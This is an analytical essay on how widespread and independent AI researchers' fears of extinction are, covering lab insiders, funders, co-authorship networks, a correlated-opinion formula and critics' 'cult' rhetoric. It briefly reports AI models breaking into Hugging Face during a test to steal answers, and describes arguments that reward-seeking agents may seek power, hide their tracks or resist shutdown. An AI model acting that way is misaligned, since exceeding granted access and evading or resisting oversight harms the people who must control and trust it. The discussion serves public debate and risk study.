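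Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was right, and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His estimate only partly supports Coxon's claim, because it covers the period to 2036, well past the end of the decade.

More researchers followed, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by nine people, including Coxon and Hubinger. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less definite and said he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction. Paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building AI.

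On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board. He had once led OpenAI's alignment work and, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a higher risk in the second and third years, at about 6% each, than in the first. He warned that the numbers are subjective and don't come from a precise model.

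Christiano argues that once AI can do all of AI research, six months of AI building better AI might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He also points out that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. An agent might learn to pursue the reward, or something that usually goes with it, by seeking power and covering its tracks. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger isn't only theoretical. If people built superintelligence without better methods of alignment, he expects they would lose control of it for good, and "most people could die".

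Christiano was no less worried by November. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that, unless the labs slow down, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year. He was estimating AI's capabilities, not the likelihood of an overthrow. He also thought no current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

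On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

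None of this shows how common the fear is at the labs. Zeteo set out to collect warnings, so everyone on its list gave one. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn in July, and two dozen sources can describe a debate among them but can't show how many hold each view. Mills' report was mainly about whether models are safe to release. An employee might oppose releasing a model because criminals could use it for hacking, without expecting it to kill everyone.

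But the warnings do show that some insiders worry too. Hubinger and Pachocki hold senior technical posts at the two companies, and both spoke under their own names.

### Where the best-known researchers stand

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are the most prominent academics who worry about existential risk from AI. According to Zeteo, Hinton said on the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of human extinction was a reasonable estimate. He has long argued that there are very few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones, and that digital minds have an advantage over people because copies can share everything they learn.

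Bengio fears both AI with the wrong goals and people who misuse it. Supporting the superintelligence statement, he said scientists must first learn to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Russell worries that developers don't know what their systems are trying to do. Struckman and Kupiec recount that he asked a researcher who had studied GPT-4 whether it had developed its own goals, and the researcher replied, "We have no idea". Russell described the superintelligence statement as simply a request for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could well cause extinction.

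Yann LeCun, by contrast, was still unworried in 2026. He has argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into AI systems as they build safety into aircraft. Arvind Narayanan expects AI to spread slowly enough for people to decide how much power to give it.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made their best-known arguments about extinction in 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Ng couldn't see how AI would cause extinction, and he accused some large companies of encouraging the fear to avoid competing with free, open-source models. Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio in public. Mitchell thought it incoherent to imagine a machine clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions.

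Mitchell's objection works against stories in which AI misunderstands a request, but not against Christiano's argument. A system that seeks reward might understand what people want and still do something else. The Hugging Face break-in is a small example, since it's hard to believe the models thought OpenAI wanted them to steal the answers. It also counts against the idea that people will decide how much power AI gets, because nobody had given those models access to Hugging Face. But escaping a test environment is far easier than taking control of the world, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own.

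These names show that neither side consists of cranks, but not which view is more common, because a journalist could easily fill a page with distinguished researchers from either.

### What people gain and lose by speaking

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, that sceptics suspect the labs of using warnings to make their products seem all-powerful. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* gives them some grounds for suspicion. Both companies endorsed it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Employees who signed the statement were agreeing with their bosses, and it did not commit their companies to anything.

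However, a lab that sincerely feared a catastrophe might have supported the same statement. If slowing down alone means losing to a less careful rival, a frightened company and a cynical one would both prefer rules that bind everybody. Companies' responses to rules that would bind them are more revealing. Alex Bores, a New York politician, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. This suggests that the company's actions don't match its words, but it also counts against the theory that labs spread fear to get regulation.

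A warning can cost individual employees money. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's post could complicate Anthropic's share sale, which could hurt colleagues who owned shares. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the company went public. Coxon gave up his job about seven weeks before Anthropic filed to sell its shares, though he may have kept any shares he had already earned.

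Anthropic warned in the filing that its technology "could pose catastrophic or existential risk to humanity", according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe, although a filing would also be an unusual place for a marketing stunt.

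Employees may keep quiet because of their salaries, shares, loyalty or fear of looking foolish. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers of the extinction statement kept it short because people found it difficult to voice such concerns. By 2026 this may have been less of a problem inside the labs, where an employee could warn of extinction and the chief executive would largely agree. Staff there who think the danger is exaggerated may now be the ones who hesitate to speak. A confidential survey of randomly chosen employees would remove much of the pressure on both groups, but only the companies have the staff lists to run one.

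## How closely the worried researchers are connected

The links between worried researchers hardly affect how many researchers share the fear, but they do affect how much evidence of danger their agreement provides. If a hundred researchers fear an AI catastrophe because they all learned about it in the same place, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached that conclusion alone.

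The critics are right that a network exists, with its own forums, fellowships, prizes and donors, and close ties to at least one frontier lab. It's much harder to show that researchers wouldn't worry without it.

### How the AI safety field recruits

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the network's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and longtermists, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In their view, the community's recruiting and research sustain each other.

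They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student whose career and opinions about AI come from the same source. She wants to use her skills ethically, so she joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. She then chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends her spare time reading safety papers on the same forums.

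Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his company went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong", with members throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. This supports Josh Marshall's description of a small circle of people in influential positions. *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of posts by a member of Open Philanthropy's AI grants team, similarly credits most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people working mostly out of public view, many of whom had read about AI risk years before.

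But Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community sustains itself, not how many AI researchers belong to it or whether its members would have worried anyway. A student who joins a group about AI risk probably finds the subject interesting already. To separate persuasion from self-selection, someone would have to record students' opinions before they joined and follow them for years, along with similar students who never joined. The experiments described earlier are weak evidence for self-selection. Neither Field's short warnings nor FRI's eight weeks of discussion changed many minds, but neither is much like spending years among worried friends and colleagues.

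The study also didn't look closely at other communities, such as AI ethics, so it can't show that this one is unusually closed. Many young fields have grown through student groups, prizes and a few generous donors. Ahmed is also a critic of the AI safety field. The Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* introduces her account of a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". She may well have described its institutions accurately, but her interpretation deserves as much caution as the community's own.

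### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is a more measurable sign of how closely researchers are connected. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model classified as relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted 2,874 papers as pure safety because they had only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" or "loss of control", and 2,959 as pure ethics because they had only ethics keywords. The other 609 had both.

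They then mapped which researchers had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links between the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% were between authors in the same group. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% with other ethics authors.

These figures make the groups look more separate than they are. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both sides. The three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation assigned each of these authors to one side, and in that case about half of all links would have stayed within a group by chance. The definitions also create some of the separation. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have co-written a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because the joint paper would count towards both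 people's scores. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels at random, but that doesn't remove this problem.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. The figure was still 52.9% after they shuffled the labels, so it is weak evidence that the link between the fields depends unusually heavily on a few people. Well-connected people are on a lot of the shortest routes in most networks. The length of the chains is more telling, and by this measure the divide is real but modest. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other through five links or fewer, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

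You also can't tell from keywords who fears extinction. Marta, the invented researcher who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance, would probably count as an ethics author if she wrote about scanners that misread some patients. Somebody who studies reward hacking because it makes products unreliable would count as a safety author. Still, the whole field is unlikely to be a group of 40 or 50 acquaintances, since the study found 1,233 people who had written at least two papers in its sample and used only safety keywords.

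However, Roytburg and Miller may have missed the most closed part of the field, because they looked only at conferences and left out preprints. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. A map of who comments on whose forum posts might look much more tightly knit.

### Who pays

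The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. "Field-building" means bringing in and supporting new people, so Coefficient Giving openly pays for some of the recruitment that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

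Coefficient Giving also funds causes other than AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that its support for global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell would reach $4.5 billion over three years.

The best-known research on who funds groups focused on existential risk from AI is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Eva Roytburg (2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt documented hundreds of these groups and traced much of their money to a few donors in the EA movement: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt put the donors' total spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion and called the result a "top down" movement. David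 Sacks took his "Doomer Industrial Complex" from this research.

The total depends heavily on what it includes. Weiss-Blatt wrote on X that earlier summaries had arrived at $500 million and $883 million because they left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Including that money roughly doubled both figures. A rival map by the Bull Moose Project, which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes from the New York Post, reached $5.9 billion, but it also counted more than $611 million in political donations, which donors may have made for many reasons besides AI.

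Weiss-Blatt's map shows where the money came from and that it is highly concentrated. But it puts university laboratories, campaign groups and blogs in one "ecosystem", and Eva Roytburg points out that they share similar language without necessarily coordinating. Some want a pause, while others do technical research inside the companies that a pause would stop. The map also can't show whether researchers became worried after receiving grants or applied for them because they were already worried. Wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious isn't an argument for it, but it also "isn't an argument against it", as Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg.

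A map of one side's donors also doesn't show whether that side has unusual amounts of money. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend without limit), began with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York politician who criticised OpenAI's lobbying. Bores lost, but the writer Molly White found that, on the other side, a fund backed by Anthropic had spent about $3.5 million supporting him before the vote.

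So AI companies and their executives were funding both sides of the same election. Not all of their employees agreed with them. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic is the critics' best example of this network. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Some of Nolan's sources also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Its early investors Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

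Torres's description of Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" therefore fits its early years fairly well, but it is less clear how well it fits a company with more than 5,000 employees. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the share sale enriched many employees who are open effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight" or at least curious about EA. Such a broad category is hard to test, because an employee who denies being an effective altruist could still be counted as hiding.

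The share sale could also send much more money around the same circle. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and its co-founders have pledged 80% of theirs. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and will probably be one of the two main channels for the new giving.

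Some of that money would pay for checks on AI companies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Some people in the field share this worry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the labs lost 80% of their value, and suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth also depends heavily on AI.

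This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't obviously encourage alarm. A donor who owns AI shares could lose a lot of money if governments stopped companies from developing more powerful models. Grantees who worry about offending such a donor have a reason to say that AI is dangerous enough to need research, but also a reason not to demand a halt.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Jacob Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters and called for a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was trying to show that a lab can be both careful and commercially successful, so that its rivals compete on safety too.

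The split is good evidence that the network doesn't make its members agree about what to do. But the people outside the building and many of those inside it feared the same thing, so the split does little to show that they came to fear AI independently.

### What a hundred connected opinions are worth

Statisticians can quantify this problem. Suppose n people each estimate the same risk, their errors all have variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. When r is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict anyone else's, and when r is 1, everyone makes the same error.

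Averaging the estimates cancels out some of the errors, but not the part that people share. The variance of the average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of k fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be as reliable as the n connected ones:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100 / 10.9, or about 9.

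| Correlation between errors | 100 opinions are worth | 1,000 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When people's errors are even weakly correlated, adding more people soon stops helping. The effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit is 10 when r is 0.1. At that level, the 1,324 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* would count as about ten independent opinions.

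The 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real correlation before the outcome, because that requires knowing people's errors. Estimating it from how much people agree would also be a mistake, because people can agree by being right, just as two accurate thermometers in the same room give the same reading. The formula is about the errors people share, for example because they all trusted the same faulty argument.

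It also treats everyone as equally well informed and equally connected. Employees who have all tested the same unreleased model aren't independent witnesses, but each may know more than an outsider who has only read about it. In real networks, people also cluster in groups. If 100 researchers belong to ten separate groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, their opinions are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Adding a new group would increase that number much more than adding the same number of people to an existing group.

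*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with AI safety experts, asked participants to reason from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to other people's opinions. This may stop someone from repeating a respected colleague's estimate, but it can't undo the influence of years of reading the same things.

The same discount applies to people who aren't worried. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the 88 superforecasters in FRI's tournament would count as about nine independent forecasters, and their shared underestimate of AI's progress suggests that their errors are connected. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for AI as normal technology together, so they count as closer to one opinion than two. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre that Narayanan has directed, Ahmed's co-authors were also her colleagues there.

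Sceptics may share financial interests as well. Leading the Future's backers had money in AI companies that regulation might hold back. Yann LeCun worked for many years at Meta, and no Meta leaders appeared on the Center for AI Safety's list of prominent signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. But working at Meta doesn't determine what people think, since Meta AI's chief scientist later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If shared ties are a reason to count a hundred worried researchers as only nine independent opinions, they are also a reason to give less weight to agreement among sceptics.

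### Worried researchers outside the network

The best evidence that the concern extends beyond one circle is AI Impacts' survey of conference authors, chosen without regard to affiliation. More than half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, though few had a particular interest in the subject.

The median estimate didn't rise between 2016 and 2023, despite years of grants, career programmes and publicity. Anyone who thinks donors' money created the concern has to explain why.

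These researchers could still have picked up the network's ideas. Ahmed and colleagues point out that talk of existential risk had reached the news and governments by then, and conference authors everywhere read many of the same papers. If the correlation between any two people's answers were only 0.01, the 2,704 answers to the question about an extremely bad outcome would provide about as much evidence as 96 independent ones. The survey is therefore much better evidence of how many researchers are concerned than of whether they are right.

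Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio don't owe their careers to AI safety donors, since both were famous for their work on neural networks long before they became known for warning about extinction. They may be less independent of each other, because they have worked in the same small research tradition for decades. But LeCun comes from that tradition too and reached the opposite conclusion, so belonging to it doesn't determine a researcher's view of the risk.

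The basic worry is also older than any of the organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". He wrote this 49 years before LessWrong existed. Later researchers may have got the idea from him, directly or through others, so his view and theirs aren't fully independent either.

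## Who uses the cult label, about whom, and to what end

In 2023 the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted governments to leave AI companies alone, called the fear of AI a cult. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026), a writer who campaigns for democracy and human rights, used the same word for the billionaires building AI. She wants people to start resisting AI companies. Because both sides use the label, it doesn't show on its own which side a speaker is on.

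The best-known examples use variants of the phrase "AGI cult". Maréchal writes "AI cult" and "cult of AI", Yann LeCun has said "apocalyptic cult", and a headline in the British magazine The New World has "cult of Anthropic". Other writers use related words such as "prophets", "millenarian" or "hoax".

### Investors and officials against safety advocates

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 7,000-word essay published by his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone "a conspiracy theory about math and code" and describes the movement around that fear as a cult. Shin (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

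His best argument is about who gains from regulation. He borrows a distinction from the history of Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich once it was illegal. In the essay, safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are AI executives who want the government to keep out their competitors. He gives the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. Reformers wanted to curb banks that were "too big to fail", but he says those banks turned the law to their advantage and are now much larger.

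Andreessen accepts that exposing people's motives isn't enough, so he also answers the fear itself. He argues that evolution gave living things a drive to survive and compete, and that AI didn't evolve, so it won't decide to kill anybody. Safety researchers reply with the argument of instrumental convergence, which says that a system with no survival instinct might still resist being switched off because it couldn't finish its task once it was off.

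He also complains that the worried side never says what would prove it wrong. This was a fair challenge in 2023, but worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of cruxes have since partly answered it by naming findings that would reassure them.

In a manifesto a few months later, Andreessen criticised a much wider group. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he listed "existential risk" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Many people who work on tech ethics think talk of extinction is a distraction, but Andreessen placed them in the same campaign as the people they criticise.

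TIME's *Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun calling fears of existential risk from AI "preposterous" and likening them to an "apocalyptic cult". In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he and the AI researcher François Chollet say that predictions of doom make people feel helpless. People who think disaster is inevitable may become anxious or depressed and stop looking for solutions.

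That might happen to some people, but it doesn't describe the movement's leaders very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone, but he still proposes a solution. He insists that "only law can prevent extinction", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026).

LeCun also argued that a few powerful companies controlling AI would be a far bigger danger than a hypothetical doomsday, according to a report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* (2023). He was then an executive at Meta, which was giving its models away and would have suffered from rules against doing so. But many of the industry's fiercest critics share his worry about corporate power. He has also given technical reasons for doubting that AI will want to dominate people, so he isn't using the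 label in place of an argument.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, changed the accusation from irrational belief to organised manipulation. His phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" recalls Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex. Eva Roytburg reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed "propaganda money" from effective altruist donors for making Americans distrust AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

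A poll like this can't show what caused the gap, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much Dustin Moskovitz spends in each. The student Matthew Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. If so, most people's worries would be different from the one the donors funded. Open Philanthropy, which Nirit Weiss-Blatt had named as by far the largest donor, replied that it wanted to manage AI's risks in order to realise its benefits. Adelstein also dismissed the cult charge with a joke, saying he'd like to see a cult devoted to saving 50,000 lives a year.

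In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump took up the theme. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and called it a hoax that AI would destroy the world and robots would march into cities, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Basu notes that Trump had already used "hoax" for climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) recounts that two days later, an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The caption echoes Trump's 2019 promise that America would never be a socialist country.

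Trump mainly argued that only China gained from a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei had published an essay two days earlier, saying that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Amodei could easily be wrong, but Trump gives no reason to think so in the posts that ABC News quotes.

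Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question was meant to make the executives look foolish, but it undermines the theory Sacks and Andreessen prefer, that the companies want regulation because it would make them richer. Andreessen had offered an answer to Trump's question three years earlier, with his story about the banks.

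### Critics of the builders and the worriers together

Maréchal belongs to a second group of critics, who think the people building AGI and the people afraid of it share one set of beliefs. The best-known name for those beliefs is TESCREAL, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined in 2023. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, which hopes to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits
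- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to transform the world suddenly
- modern cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space
- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies grew out of one another and inherited attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics. They also make a stronger, practical argument that an engineer can test a program that looks for tumours by giving it scans, but nobody knows how to test a machine that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of pursuing AGI.

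The practical argument doesn't depend on anyone belonging to a cult, or even sharing an ideology. Some researchers who worry about existential risk more or less agree with it, including Yoshua Bengio, who supported the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

The obvious objection to the acronym is that it groups people with opposite aims. Yudkowsky wants the law to stop superintelligence, while Elon Musk sells shares in a company that promises to build it. Gebru and Torres can reply that both men assume AGI is possible and that humanity's future depends on it. The two do have that in common, but climate scientists and oil companies both believe that oil burns, and people don't usually treat them as one movement. The important question is whether the shared assumption is true, which a history of who influenced whom can't settle.

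Maréchal reports that some of her colleagues find the acronym off-putting, and she is happy to use other terms. The writer Adam Becker calls it "the ideology of technological salvation", and Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". Maréchal's main example is Musk, whose company SpaceX told investors that the industry was close to creating AGI or something beyond it. She thinks the believers want to replace human labour with machines and democracy with rule by oligarchs, and she fears that politicians ignore them because their ideas sound too strange to matter. She admits that Musk is among the most extreme of them, so it is risky to infer from his views what everyone at an AI company thinks.

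Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* similarly describes a "new-age religion" in Silicon Valley that regards humanity as a transitional species. An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws a more careful comparison between the futures imagined by the technologists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil and many Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, in which a period of upheaval also comes before a paradise. The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) treats "boomers" and "doomers" as two camps with a common faith in AGI. Andreessen had called the fear of AGI a conspiracy theory, and a 2025 essay in MIT Technology Review applied the same term to AGI itself.

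The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna direct much of their mockery at people who might otherwise be allies. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing opponent of corporate power, hosted a panel on AI's existential threat, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as a speaker. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, with Maréchal as their guest, Bender and Hanna (2026) called the panel part of Sanders's "descent into doomerism" and the panellists "x-riskers".

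Other critics of the industry see an opportunity in the same fear. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, also rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity. But he thinks that what the big technology companies are actually doing is bad enough, and that fear of extinction may strengthen the movement against them. He and Bender seem to disagree more about tactics than about AI.

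Three pieces from the autumn of 2026 show critics treating the risk itself in different ways. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article in The Intercept, calls the executives' warnings "millenarian narratives", after movements that expect a coming catastrophe to transform the world. She declines to guess what the executives believe. She argues that, regardless of their beliefs, talk of extinction lets them avoid addressing existing harms, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She wants that opposition to continue.

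Her argument about timing doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere, and neither does their argument about the danger. Even if they raised it partly to change the subject, people would still want to know about a real danger.

In Prospect, Philip Ball writes that the real counter-argument is about "the framing" rather than "numbers or probabilities". He objects that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on human extinction, and he quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. This is a good reason not to accept Evan Hubinger's 10% on trust, but it doesn't justify replacing it with zero, which is also an estimate.

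Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, is the most careful of the three about this, though at least as rude. He couldn't find a name for the overlapping circles of rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, so he coined "ERL" in September and "REL nexus" in October. In the site's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he calls the popular versions of their ideas absurd but warns that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

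A friend then sent Marshall a report on AI risk by the RAND Corporation, an old and well-connected American think tank. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he says he found its advice sensible: developers should show that a system is safe before building or releasing it, and public institutions should be in charge. But when he checked the footnotes, most led back to people he calls "top-line weirdos", including Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, or to institutes close to them. He concluded that he had no reliable narrators.

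The footnotes are a good reason to check RAND's assumptions, but they matter less for its advice, which Marshall defends by comparing AI with munitions and nuclear power, without relying on Bostrom. People outside the circle also describe the risk, including the conference authors in AI Impacts' survey. They may be poor forecasters, but few of them belong to the group Marshall calls weirdos.

### The cult of one company

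d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, applies the label to a single company. The article appeared in The New World on 25 November, less than a week after Anthropic's shares began trading. Matthew d'Ancona writes of "hubris presenting itself as morality" and of a group of brilliant young people whose confidence in their own goodness has led them to "cult-like and even explicitly religious places".

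Andreessen uses the word to calm people down, but d'Ancona thinks Anthropic's speed is bringing a catastrophe closer. His subtitle calls the company's staff "The 'good guys' who could kill us all", and he faults the believers for carrying on even though they know about the danger.

The best evidence for his argument is how much power a few people have acquired while claiming to be the responsible ones. At the opening price, Anthropic's 5,300 employees were worth an average of $59 million each. D'Ancona counts $390 billion for good causes in pledges from founders and staff and contributions from the company. People who expect to give away that much money may easily believe that the way they made it was right. But large gifts and moral confidence are also common among philanthropists whom nobody calls cultists.

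Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, had already answered part of the religious charge in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (Balwit, 2026). She describes a running joke at Bay Area parties that AI researchers are "building God", and says nobody she has met means it literally or thinks they are making something divine. This is only partly reassuring, since her essay also suggests that the work has brought its builders "to the edge of where He might be". But someone can take religious questions seriously without worshipping a computer, and outsiders who hear the line may not realize it is a joke.

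### The claim that warnings are marketing

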